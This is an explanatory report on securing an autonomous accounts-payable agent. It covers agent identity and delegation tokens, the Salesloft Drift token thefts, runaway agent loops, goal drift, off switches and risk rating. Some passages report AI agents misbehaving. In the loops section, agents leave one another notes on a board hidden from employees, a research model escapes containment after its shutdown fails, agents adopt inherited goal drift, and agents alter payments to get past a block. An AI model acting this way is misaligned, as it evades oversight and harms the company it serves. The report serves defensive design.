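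The third option gives the agent its own identity and short-lived authority from Maria for each task. The agent proves its identity with a certificate, then receives a token that names both the agent and Maria and allows the agent to edit this supplier's contact details for ten minutes. The accounting system would refuse the change of bank account and log the attempt as made by the agent, acting for Maria. Someone who stole the token could edit only this supplier's contact details, and only until the token expired. The company could disable the agent without affecting Maria or the other programs.

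This design also has limits. Many systems check a token's signature without contacting its issuer, so they may keep accepting the token until it expires, even after the company has disabled the agent. A hijacked agent can also misuse whatever its token allows. Such narrow tokens sometimes won't allow everything the task requires. SpruceID, which sells digital identity software, proposes that the agent then ask a human approver or another authorised agent for more access. Each request should include enough context for someone to judge it later without having followed the task. However, frequent requests would lead to approval fatigue.

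### Token exchange and delegation

Token exchange is a way to pass on part of someone's authority. A program gives a token to the company's authorisation server, which issues tokens, and gets back a different token for a particular purpose. For example, if Maria wants to know whether an order has arrived:

1. Maria signs in and asks the accounts-payable agent. The server gives the agent a token for her request.
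2. The agent starts a search sub-agent and passes it the token.
3. The sub-agent sends the token to the server, with proof of its own identity, and asks for permission to read orders.
4. The server checks its rules and issues a new token, which the sub-agent presents to the accounting system.

The new token might contain this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| On behalf of | Maria |
| Current actor | Search sub-agent |
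| Earlier actor | Accounts-payable agent |
| Valid at | The accounting system only |
| Permission | Read orders from supplier 118 |
| Expires | In five minutes |

This is delegation, because the token shows who is acting and for whom. The 2020 token exchange standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only Maria. The log would then be as uninformative as with a borrowed login. A vendor's assurance that its product "supports token exchange" doesn't show which one it uses, so a reviewer should ask to see a log entry.

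A delegation chain has two weaknesses. Under the standard, the server's rules determine whether each new token is narrower than the last, so a badly configured server could give the sub-agent all of Maria's access. The receiving system must also ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request. If an attacker had taken over the accounts-payable agent, that agent's name would appear in the log, but the receiving system wouldn't block the sub-agent because of it. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that is meant to ensure authority shrinks at each handover. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a ban on unapproved delegation unless it has an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

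### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' accounts in Salesforce, a widely used database for sales and customer support. According to The Hacker News (2025), attackers breached Salesloft and stole these tokens and refresh tokens. A program can use a refresh token to get new access tokens without anyone's approval, so short expiry times on access tokens give little protection once a refresh token is stolen.

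Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers then exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. They counted the records of customers, sales, users and support cases, then downloaded them; one query requested up to 10,000 cases. They also searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other services. Support cases are a good place to find passwords because people sometimes paste them into requests for help. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations, though the number that lost data may be lower.

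The attackers used the tokens to query Salesforce directly, so it made no difference how well Drift's model resisted prompt injection. In STRIDE the threat is spoofing, and in OWASP's list it is ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse. A customer's threat model would have needed a line such as "someone steals the token that Salesloft holds for us and exports our customer records". To identify this threat, the team would have had to include Salesloft's token store in its diagram, even though the store was on another company's servers.

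A company that used Drift could have limited the records that Drift could read, set an alarm for bulk exports, and accepted Drift's token only from Salesloft's own network addresses. Many of the attackers' connections came through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, so an address rule would probably have blocked them.

The incident also shows that a name in a log does not prove who used the credential. Larsen and colleagues told companies to look for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user", the identity whose credential the attackers were using. The useful clues were the network addresses and the names of the attackers' programs, such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". The attackers deleted some traces of their queries but left the logs intact. An agent's log should therefore record where each request came from as well as whose credential it carried, and the agent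 should not be able to edit the log.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the thefts began. On 28 August investigators confirmed that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised, and each customer had to identify those tokens.

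### Credentials and agents that nobody has listed

A company can revoke only the credentials it knows about. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a registry that ties each agent's identity to its approved role. They also recommend regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't registered.

The comparison works best when it starts from the other systems' records. The accounts-payable team could get a list of every key, token and account that the bank, the mail provider and the accounting system accept. Suppose the registry has one bank key but the bank lists two. A contractor might have set up the extra key during the agent's trial month, and nobody cancelled it. The agent doesn't use that key, so monitoring the agent would never reveal it.

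Each registry entry needs a named owner, the date of last use, an expiry date and instructions for revoking the credential. The owner field is the most likely to go out of date. When someone leaves the company, HR closes their account, but the agents they set up may keep running.

A registry won't reveal an agent that runs under an employee's login, because the login is legitimate and already recorded. The company can look for indirect signs, such as an account that edits two hundred records in a minute or is active all night. It can also make registering an agent easier than sharing a password. NIST says that for consumers the "secure path" must also be the "easy path", and the same is probably true for employees working to a deadline.

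### The state of the standards

Companies can improve on shared passwords without waiting for new standards. NIST says they can already issue tokens that have narrow permissions and are valid at only one system. Booth and colleagues list several existing standards that could each meet part of this need.

| Question | Standard | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Which running program is calling? | SPIFFE | Cryptographic identities for programs |
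| What may it do? | OAuth 2.0 and the draft 2.1 | Tokens that carry limited permissions |
| Who signed in? | OpenID Connect | Proof of identity, built on OAuth |
| How does the company create and remove identities? | SCIM | A common way to update accounts across systems |
| Which rules decide access? | Next Generation Access Control | Rules based on attributes of users and data |

NIST has yet to show how to combine them for agents. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed a project that would build working examples from commercial products and end in a practice guide. The proposal drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, now summarises the comments and invites further feedback on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page mostly uses "SI", for super intelligence,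 in place of AI). NIST followed its August blog post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. Related work on tokens is further along. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, which cover how government agencies and cloud providers issue, verify and revoke them, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

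Actual identity systems lag behind the specifications. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST that agents expect fine-grained answers from identity systems that are still maturing. US agencies also have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

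Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, which uses OAuth as its main method of authorisation. OAuth protects the connection between the agent and the tool, but the tool often has a second connection to the system behind it. If an order-search tool logs in to the accounting system with a shared account, the accounting log will show only that account, even if the agent identified itself to the tool. Reviewers therefore need to check both connections. The protocol also lets a tool ask the user for more information partway through a task. NIST warns that someone could use this feature to collect passwords, and the protocol's specification advises against requesting sensitive information this way.

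NIST's project will initially exclude agents from untrusted sources outside the organisation. Banks already have to deal with such agents because some customers give them access to their accounts. On 19 November 2026, Chia Der Jiun, managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, announced plans for a "Know Your Agent" protocol. Tan (2026), in *MAS to develop Know Your Agent protocol for finance*, describes it as a proposal to help financial institutions establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate before they decide what it may do. AsiaOne's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026) adds that institutions will be able to use the protocol to find out whom the agent represents, where it comes from and how reliable it is.

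With such a protocol, the accounts-payable agent's bank could learn that the agent may pay only confirmed suppliers, and could refuse a payment to anyone else. At present the bank sees only a valid key. The protocol wouldn't stop a fraudulent payment that fell within the agent's mandate, and Chia left open who would be responsible if an agent exceeded its instructions. He advises people not to give agents their financial logins until there are better safeguards.

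### Is an agent a principal or only an application?

The six agencies tell developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. A principal is any party that a system can recognise and give permissions to. A sceptic could reply that an agent is only an application, like a spreadsheet, which has no identity of its own and whose user is responsible for the result. On this view, a separate identity adds another credential that could be stolen and lets the responsible person blame the agent.

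The sceptic is right about responsibility, since an agent can't repay money or appear in court. The agencies don't suggest otherwise, and they tell organisations to define legal accountability in their policies. Part of the disagreement may come from the word "principal", which in law means the person on whose behalf an agent acts, nearly the reverse of what the agencies mean by it.

An agent treated as an application can still have an identity separate from the user's. OAuth has long given each application its own identifier. NIST wants agents to have unique identifiers and credentials tied to the person or system that operates them, which keeps the responsible person on record.

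An accounts-payable agent usually starts work because a supplier's email has arrived, not because anyone has asked it to. It can't borrow the supplier's authority, because the supplier has no right to make payments from the company's account. Recording a clerk as the requester would make the log false. The agent therefore needs its own standing authority, under a written mandate from the head of accounts payable, and the company can't record that authority properly unless the agent is a distinct principal. For an assistant that works only while an employee is using it, being a distinct principal matters less, provided that its tokens name both the assistant and the employee.

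The agencies' advice is less clear about how many identities to create. If every sub-agent that runs for thirty seconds had its own registry entry, the registry would be too long to read. Booth and colleagues ask whether the details of an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. Using both seems best, with a lasting identity for the agent and a temporary one for each sub-agent, linked to the agent's.

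Industry largely agrees with the agencies. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy and Cloudflare among those that favour separate agent identities with verifiable credentials. Several of these companies sell identity or security services, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. The better argument for separate identities is practical, because a company that can't distinguish the agent from its users can't switch off one without the other.

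### Replacing the accounts-payable agent's shared account

Suppose a reporting program and a payroll export also use the service account that the agent's order search and record editor share. If that account changes a supplier's bank details at 2:14 one morning, any of the four could be responsible, as could anyone who has copied the password from a configuration file. The company could replace the account like this:

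1. List every program that uses the account, from the network addresses in a log that covers at least one month-end.
2. Give each program its own identity, with only the access it needs.
3. Change the shared password and see what stops working. A program that nobody listed may turn up here.
4. Close the account.

If the bank accepts only a permanent key, the company can keep that key in a small payment service that the model can't read. The agent presents a token that expires after ten minutes to the service, which checks the payment and adds the key. A hijacked agent could still request payments, but it couldn't reveal the key.

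The blast radius depends heavily on how long a stolen credential works. At $10,000 a payment and twenty payments an hour, a thief with a ten-minute token could make about three payments, worth $30,000. A thief who had the bank key for twelve days, the time between the first Drift thefts and the revocation, could steal up to $11.5 million even with a cap of $40,000 an hour. If staff noticed only at the end of the twelve days, the 24-hour hold would save only the last day's payments.

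The log should name the agent and the mandate under which it paid for routine invoices, and also the clerk for tasks that a clerk requests. The team should also test revocation by announcing, without warning, that the bank key has leaked and timing how long it takes until the bank refuses a payment made with it. That delay counts towards the hours in the blast-radius formula.

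## Autonomous loops

With a valid credential, the accounts-payable agent can repeat its loop dozens of times before a clerk looks at anything. Syed and colleagues define an agentic system partly as one that people check far less often than it acts.

An agent's loop usually ends when the model stops calling tools. That depends on the model's output, which depends on what the tools return, so a reviewer can't tell from the code how many steps the agent will take. By contrast, an ordinary program that pays a list of 400 invoices might try each payment up to three times and finish at the end of the list, and a reviewer can read both limits in the code.

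Such a loop can fail in four ways:

| Failure | Example at the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|
| It never stops | The inbox reader returns nothing for a damaged PDF, and the agent keeps requesting it |
| It stops too late | The agent sends the same payment three times before it gets a confirmation |
| It drifts from its goal | The agent gradually puts speed first and stops checking whether goods arrived |
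| It spreads an error | The agent records a delivery that never came, and a stock-ordering agent relies on the record |

A step limit would end the requests for the damaged PDF, but three payments could easily fit within it. Drift is harder to notice because each step may look reasonable. Once an error has reached other agents, stopping the agent that made it doesn't correct the others.

### Infinite loops in source code

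Popular agent frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI let developers cap the number of steps in the loop. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for projects where this cap was missing or didn't work. They define an infinite agentic loop as a path that can keep triggering calls to models, tools or other agents with no effective limit.

They collected 6,549 agent projects from the code-sharing site GitHub, containing 33 million lines of code, and left out tutorials and isolated examples. Their program, IAL-Scan, analyses code without running it:

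1. It translates each project into a common description of its model calls, tool calls, stored data and limits, because frameworks express these differently.
2. It joins them into a graph. This includes links that the framework creates behind the scenes, such as one agent handing a task to another.
3. It searches the graph for cycles that can repeat a costly call or keep adding to the text the model reads.
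4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count.
5. A language model removes candidates that look harmless.

The graph search produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model cut these to 74. Two of the researchers then inspected all 74 and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, so 91.9% of the program's reports were correct. The other six loops had limits that the program couldn't trace, such as a counter outside the loop.

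None of the 68 failures had a strong limit on the repeated path. In 28 of them a tool's result controlled the retries, and in 26 the model's output determined when to stop; some had more than one cause. One failure was in a virtual assistant from Nvidia's AI Blueprints collection. If the model returned an empty answer, the code added the line "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and called the model again. The code had no cap on retries, so a model that kept returning empty answers would receive an ever longer conversation. The researchers judged that 65 of the failures could run up bills and tie up the model.

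The 47 projects are only 0.7% of those searched, but the true share is probably higher. Hou and colleagues also had two general-purpose AI tools search the 264 projects, and their extra alerts led to seven confirmed failures that IAL-Scan had missed. Nobody searched the other 6,285 projects in this way. IAL-Scan covers only Python code built with eight frameworks. In three runs on the same candidates, its language model kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures.

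The researchers confirmed the failures by reading code, so their figures don't measure how often these loops ran out of control in use or what they cost. IAL-Scan also can't detect an agent that stays within its limits but makes no progress. A company could use a scan like this on its own agent's code before launch, but it would still have to test the running agent.

### How errors and calls multiply

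A loop that stops on time can still go wrong, because every extra step is another chance of an error. If each step has a 1% error rate and errors are independent, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

To complete 100 steps without an error 95% of the time, the agent would need an error rate of about one step in 2,000. The accounts-payable agent has shorter tasks. If it takes five steps per invoice at the 1% error rate, it processes about 95% of invoices without an error, which still leaves around 20 a day with one.

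In practice, one error makes others more likely. If the agent misreads a supplier's name, it will probably also find the wrong order and compare the wrong prices. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, warn that a minor early error can lead to high-impact actions later. At the same average error rate, fewer tasks fail when errors cluster like this, but the failures are more serious. In the extreme case, with an average error rate of 1% per step, one task in a hundred goes wrong at every step and the other 99 succeed without error.

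Agents can also correct their own mistakes. If a check after each step catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of getting 100 steps right rises to about 90%. A team therefore can't use a per-step error rate alone to predict how many invoices its agent will get right, and has to test the agent on whole invoices.

If agents can start other agents, the number of calls can grow very quickly. Suppose that one request leads to a call that starts three more, each of which starts another three, down to a depth of six. The total number of calls is

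1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,093

Two-thirds of them are at the deepest level, so limiting the depth to five would cut the total to 364.

Real systems rarely branch so regularly. Most calls finish without starting any others, and if each call starts 0.9 more on average, one request leads to only about ten calls in total. But failures may increase branching, because software retries failed calls. If three layers of software each try a failing call three times, the bank at the end of the chain receives 27 requests for one payment.

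The cost of a loop can rise faster than the number of steps, because the model usually rereads the whole conversation at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 1.3 million tokens over 50 steps and about 5 million over 100.

### Drift, and errors that spread

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of goal drift, which need different repairs. In commitment drift, the goal has disappeared from the text the model is working on. In binding drift, the goal is still in the text, but the model no longer connects it to the thing it concerns.

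Suppose a clerk tells the accounts-payable agent to hold all payments to a paper supplier during a dispute. By the afternoon, the instruction may have dropped out of the agent's context, so the agent pays. Or the instruction may still be in context, but the agent holds payments to a different paper supplier. Software that repeated the instruction at every step might prevent the first mistake but not the second. If the clerk entered the hold in the payment service under the supplier's number, the agent could make neither mistake.

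Recent models seem to resist drift fairly well when they start afresh. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a stock-trading simulation in which agents had to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits. They mostly kept to that goal under pressure to abandon it. But when researchers gave them the context of a weaker agent that had already drifted, the agents often adopted the drift and failed to correct it. A company that upgrades the accounts-payable agent's model but keeps its old notes may therefore keep some of the old model's faults. It should test the new model both with those notes and with an empty memory.

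Agents that work side by side can also pass on errors. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario that begins with a shortage of resources and in which agents accept one another's invented results. The strained system then selects a malicious or badly configured tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system and compromises another agent.

The agencies recommend having redundant agents check one another's outputs, but Syed and colleagues list convergence on an incorrect view as a typical problem for agents that collaborate as peers. A check is more reliable if it uses evidence that the first agent didn't produce. For example, before the stock-ordering agent relies on a delivery that the accounts-payable agent recorded, it could look for the warehouse's own receipt.

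Agents may also influence one another through channels that the team's diagram doesn't show. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had spent months leaving one another notes on a messaging board that employees didn't know about. The comment field in a supplier's record could work similarly if several agents can read and edit it.

### Limits and where they fail

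Qi and colleagues treat budgets for tokens, time, money and energy as part of an agent's task specification, alongside its goals. The review panel could approve the accounts-payable agent to match and pay invoices using at most, say, 20 tool calls and fifty cents of model use per invoice.

Such a limit fails if it covers only part of the loop. If the agent stops after 20 calls but a queue puts every unfinished invoice back for another attempt, the agent gets 20 more calls each time, without end. Hou and colleagues similarly warn that a cap on one agent's turns doesn't limit an outer cycle that keeps calling that agent. The limit should therefore apply to each invoice across all attempts.

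A limit can also stop the agent partway through a task. If the agent reaches its limit after paying an invoice but before marking it as paid, the next run will find the invoice still marked as unpaid and pay it again. Ordinary software should therefore save a record of each payment before sending it to the bank, and update that record when the bank replies.

Timeouts limit how long the agent waits for an answer. They don't cancel the action, so a bank may complete a payment after the agent has stopped waiting.

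Progress checks look for signs that an agent is stuck, such as several identical tool calls in a row. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), errors and repeated actions are comparatively easy to fix, while drift builds up from steps that each seem plausible. If the only check comes at the end of a task, the agent may already have done a lot of work in the wrong direction. The paper proposes training a second agent to detect and correct drift during the task. This could catch problems earlier, but a company would have to test the second agent too.

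The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved version before it acts. This would catch an accounts-payable agent whose plan had become "empty the queue by five", but not one that skipped the delivery checks while its plan still read correctly. To find skipped checks, the company could have a clerk recheck a random sample of paid invoices each day.

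Tests before launch may miss problems that appear only in long runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model, in limited internal use, failed in ways the company's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, added new tests and monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access.

A circuit breaker is separate software that counts failures and blocks further calls when there are too many. The accounts-payable team could put one in the payment service and set it to block all payments after the bank fails to confirm three. After a pause, it would send the bank a harmless status request and allow payments again only if the bank replied.

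The breaker has to be outside the agent, where the model can't reset it or bypass it to try again. It also has to cover every route to the bank. It counts only failures it can detect, so a wrong payment that the bank confirms won't trigger it. Its threshold has to be high enough that it doesn't trip on every brief network fault and delay genuine payments.

### How long it takes to stop an agent

The hours in the blast-radius formula cover the time taken to notice a problem, decide to act and stop the agent. Actions already under way may add to the damage. For the stopping step, OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If that system goes down, model output also stops, so the models don't keep running unsupervised.

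The accounts-payable agent can make at most 20 payments an hour, or one every three minutes if they are evenly spaced, so a halt that takes 35 seconds would usually let through at most one more payment. Most of the three hours assumed earlier would be spent noticing the problem, so faster detection would save far more money than a faster switch.

An autonomous loop's shutdown mechanism has to work when it is triggered. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert about a misbehaving research model came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

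A company should test its off switch on the running agent, including in the middle of a payment. The test should check that sub-agents, scheduled jobs and queued payments also stop, and that no action is repeated after a restart. The switch should cut off the agent's access at the payment service, so that stopping the agent doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. *Inherited Goal Drift* raises a related concern that agents which hold firmly to their goals may also be harder to correct.

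The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, and that owners be able to restore an earlier version known to work. Restoring that version doesn't recover money already paid out, so the 24-hour hold on payments is still necessary.

### An invoice paid twice

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has an $8,400 invoice from a supplier whose bank account a clerk has confirmed:

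1. The agent asks the payment tool to pay the invoice.
2. The bank accepts the payment, but its reply gets lost.
3. After 30 seconds, the payment tool reports a timeout.
4. The model treats the timeout as a failed payment and calls the tool again.
5. The bank accepts a second payment, and this time its reply arrives.
6. The agent marks the invoice as paid.

The accounting system now shows one payment, but the bank statement shows two. The list of confirmed accounts didn't block the second payment because the money went to the right supplier, and the hourly cap didn't block it because the $16,800 total is well below the $40,000 limit. The supplier will probably refund the extra $8,400 or deduct it from a later invoice, but only after someone notices.

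An ordinary program with a careless retry rule would make the same mistake. Programmers usually prevent it with an idempotency key, a unique label that the software sends with a payment. If the bank receives the same label again, it returns the result of the first request instead of paying twice. This works only if the bank supports such labels and keeps the label until the retry arrives.

The agent may also change the request to get it through. After a timeout, it might split the $8,400 into two payments of $4,200 or alter the reference line. If the model also chose the labels, the bank would treat these as new payments. The payment service should therefore create the label from the supplier's number and the invoice number, and refuse any payment that would take the total for that invoice above the amount due. If a supplier sent a reminder under a new invoice number, the agent could still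 pay twice, so the service should also compare total payments with the value of the purchase order.

The timeout message needs to change too. "Payment failed" prompts another attempt, even though the payment may have gone through. The tool should report that the outcome is unknown, and the service should check the payment's status with the bank before allowing a retry. If the bank can't confirm the status, a clerk should take over.

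The other controls matter most when many replies go missing. Suppose the bank loses every reply for an hour but still makes the payments, and the agent tries each invoice three times. Without the labels, the limit of 20 payments an hour would allow 13 extra payments, worth about $15,600 at the average of $1,200. If the service counted only confirmed payments, its count would stay at zero, so the limit would never apply. A circuit breaker that blocked further payments after three had received no reply would allow only two extra payments, worth $2,400.

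The team can reproduce the fault with a test version of the bank's service that accepts a payment but drops the reply. The team should check the fix by counting the payments at the test bank, because the agent's own record would show only one payment whether or not the fix works.

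## How threats are rated and a decision is reached

A review panel has to weigh threats against one another and decide whether the agent may run at all. Some losses are easier to recover than others. For example, a supplier will probably refund a duplicate payment, but a fraudster won't return money sent to a forged account.

Reviewers usually rate the inherent risk first, meaning the risk before any controls. They then list the controls, examine the evidence that each one works, and rate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains. A named owner accepts or declines that risk. The panel can approve the agent, approve it with conditions, limit it to part of its task, or refuse it. Rating each threat twice shows which controls the approval depends on. For example, if the risk of forged bank details is acceptable only because a clerk phones the supplier, the panel knows that the risk will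 no longer be acceptable if clerks stop phoning.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) adds a step before the decision, in which the team turns each risk into a test with a threshold. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, advise fixing the decision rule before anyone sees the results, because a company could otherwise pick whichever threshold favours approval. In one of their experiments, a change passed only if they were 95% confident that harm occurred in at most 25% of runs, and equally confident that the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks. The accounts-payable panel might require that none of 300 forged requests changes a bank account, and that 90% of genuine invoices go through without a clerk. It needs the second requirement because an agent that refused every invoice would meet the first.

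### Ways of rating a threat

The most familiar method is a grid of likelihood against impact. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) recommends recording both in a risk register, a list of threats that the company can compare with its other risks. Many companies score each from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. Suppose a $600,000 theft once in twenty years scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact, while a $1,200 error every week scores 5 and 2. Both threats are rated 10, even though the theft costs $30,000 a year on average, the errors cost about $62,000, and only the theft could leave the company unable to pay its staff that month.

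Estimating losses in money avoids this problem. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, estimate the loss from each run of an agent and call for human review only when the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost. For the accounts-payable agent, a phone call to check new bank details might cost $10 of a clerk's time, and a successful fraud about $120,000. If the call always exposes a fraud, it pays for itself when more than one request in 12,000 is fraudulent. At three requests a week, that is one fraud in 77 years. Any plausible estimate of the fraud rate is higher than this, so the company can decide to make the calls without a good estimate.

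Other decisions depend more on the numbers, which are poor. Xu and colleagues note that no records of settled insurance claims for AI agents exist yet. Their method cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569, but they tested it on simulated customers whose losses were generated by the researchers' own rules.

OWASP has a scoring system made for agents, called AIVSS. Version 0.8 starts from a flaw's score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10, and raises it according to what the agent can do:

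score = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

B is the CVSS score. F is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, tools and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose the forged-invoice threat has a B of 7.0. The accounts-payable agent might score 1 each for autonomy, control by natural language and lasting memory; 0.5 each for tools, context, unpredictability and opacity; and 0 for the other three factors, so F is 5. With T at 0.97, the threat's score is 8.5 ("High") with weak controls and 5.7 ("Medium") with strong ones.

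Strong controls multiply a threat's score by 0.67, which reduces even the maximum of 10 to 6.7, so any threat whose controls a reviewer calls strong is rated Medium or lower. That one judgement can matter more than the ten factors together. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and plans to adjust it as companies report results. It also warns against averaging scores or treating the difference between 9.4 and 9.7 as meaningful. Its ten worked examples, which assume weak controls, are all rated High or Critical, so the bands would be of little help to a team choosing where to start.

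The score is more useful for choosing a remedy. In one example, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal, and the agent's memory and other features raise the score from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP advises restricting the agent in such cases, since repairing the underlying flaw would hardly lower the risk.

In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) leave likelihood out of the rating. Reviewers rate twelve properties from 1 to 3, including an agent's authority to act, its blast radius and the reversibility of its actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier, where it may need outside validation and board approval. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this could hold back useful products, but argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. This method is sensible for deciding how closely to examine an agent, but it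 can't rank the threats to that agent because the tier describes the agent as a whole.

The ratings also depend on who gives them. Under ARC's rubric, full authority to carry out transactions scores 3, which would put the accounts-payable agent in the highest tier. Yet ARC's own sample transaction agent scores 1 for authority and falls in the middle tier. Liu and colleagues list subjectivity as a main limitation. Two reviewers could score an agent separately and then discuss any differences. *Recursive Governance* (2026) has the business owner set the impact score and the chief risk officer countersign it. This makes the harm harder to understate for anyone who wants the agent approved.

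### Likelihood when the attacker adapts

The company can estimate how often the bank's replies will get lost by counting past failures, because the network doesn't react to the company's controls. Fraudsters, however, adapt to them, for example by changing a supplier's phone number before its bank details. A year without fraud is weak evidence about the next year if somebody publishes a working attack in the meantime. OWASP treats a demonstrated attack almost like one in active use because attacks on agents are often written in ordinary language and AI can turn a description of a flaw into a working attack.

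*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) rates a threat's likelihood separately from its impact and from the exposure that remains after controls. It updates the likelihood as incidents and test results come in. Suppose a team starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, then runs 200 attacks and none succeeds. The updated estimate is one success in 202 attempts. That estimate covers only the attacks the team thought of, and it doesn't measure how many attackers will try or how often.

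Some teams rate impact, reversibility and exposure, where exposure means who could start the harm and what they would need. A team can learn most of this from its own systems. *AURA-Eval* (2026) distinguishes technical reversibility, whether someone can restore the data, from practical reversibility, whether anyone can undo the consequences. For example, a team can restore changed bank details but usually cannot undo the consequences of the change.

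A team that ignores likelihood altogether could spend as much on a rare attack as on a common one. A reasonable compromise is to rate the likelihood of accidents by how often they happen, and that of attacks by how exposed the system is to them.

### Measuring unsafe behaviour

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose several measures that a team can calculate from an agent's logs and threat model. Suppose the accounts-payable team runs 200 tests, some with ordinary invoices and some with hostile ones, and the agent makes 1,000 tool calls. The agent breaks company policy in six tests, making eight forbidden calls in total, three of which fall outside its defined role.

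| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Action Rate | Tests with a forbidden action ÷ all tests | 6 ÷ 200 = 3% |
| Policy Adherence Rate | Actions that follow policy ÷ all actions | 992 ÷ 1,000 = 99.2% |
| Out-of-Role Action Rate | Actions outside the agent's role ÷ all actions | 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3% |
| Privilege Escalation Distance | Fewest steps from untrusted input to a privileged action | 3 |
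| Time-to-Contain | Time of containment − time the incident began | 14:40 − 12:00 = 2 h 40 min |
| Cost-Exploit Susceptibility | Expected cost of the agent's actions during an attack of a set length | 500 junk invoices a day × $0.50 = $250 a day |

The 3% and the 99.2% are different measures of the same tests, so a panel should ask which one a supplier is quoting. Cost-Exploit Susceptibility covers costs such as computing and calls to outside services but not stolen payments, which the team has to count separately.

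The Privilege Escalation Distance is 3 because an email passes through the inbox reader and the model before it changes a bank account. With a queue and a clerk in between, it would be 5. The measure counts steps regardless of their strength, so a clerk who approves everything adds as much distance as one who phones every supplier.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend running each test several times and counting it as a failure if any run fails, because an attacker can also try again. They suggest blocking a new version if its Unsafe Action Rate rises by more than two percentage points for any type of attack. With only 200 tests and a true rate of 3% for both versions, chance alone would block about one new version in ten. A small team should therefore repeat the tests before drawing conclusions.

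An average can also hide the worst result. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) uses published results for an early version of GPT-4 that could reveal email addresses from its context. The model did so in 0% of trials with no example of a leak in the prompt, 51% with one example, and 84% with three. The average is 45%, but the taxonomy grades the model on 84% because an attacker would choose the method that works best.

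### The accounts-payable register

The panel could rate each threat with three yes-or-no questions. Could it cost more than $10,000? Would the company probably fail to get the money back? Could it start without anyone breaking in or deceiving an employee? Three yeses make a threat High, two make it Medium, and fewer make it Low. The register also records the possible loss in dollars, because a $12,000 loss and a $12 million loss can get the same rating.

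| Threat and concern | Before controls | Main controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged invoice changes a supplier's bank details (tool abuse) | High: about $120,000 in a month | Only clerks change bank and contact details, after phoning a number already on file | Medium: the fraudster must also fool a clerk |
| Agent makes a run of wrong payments (excessive agency) | High: up to $600,000 in three hours | $40,000 hourly cap, 24-hour hold | Medium: up to $120,000, recoverable during the hold |
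| Thief copies the bank key (non-human identity) | High: up to $4.8 million a day, and a hijacked agent could reveal the key | Hourly cap, and a payment service that keeps the key away from the model | Medium: up to $960,000 a day, but only after a break-in |
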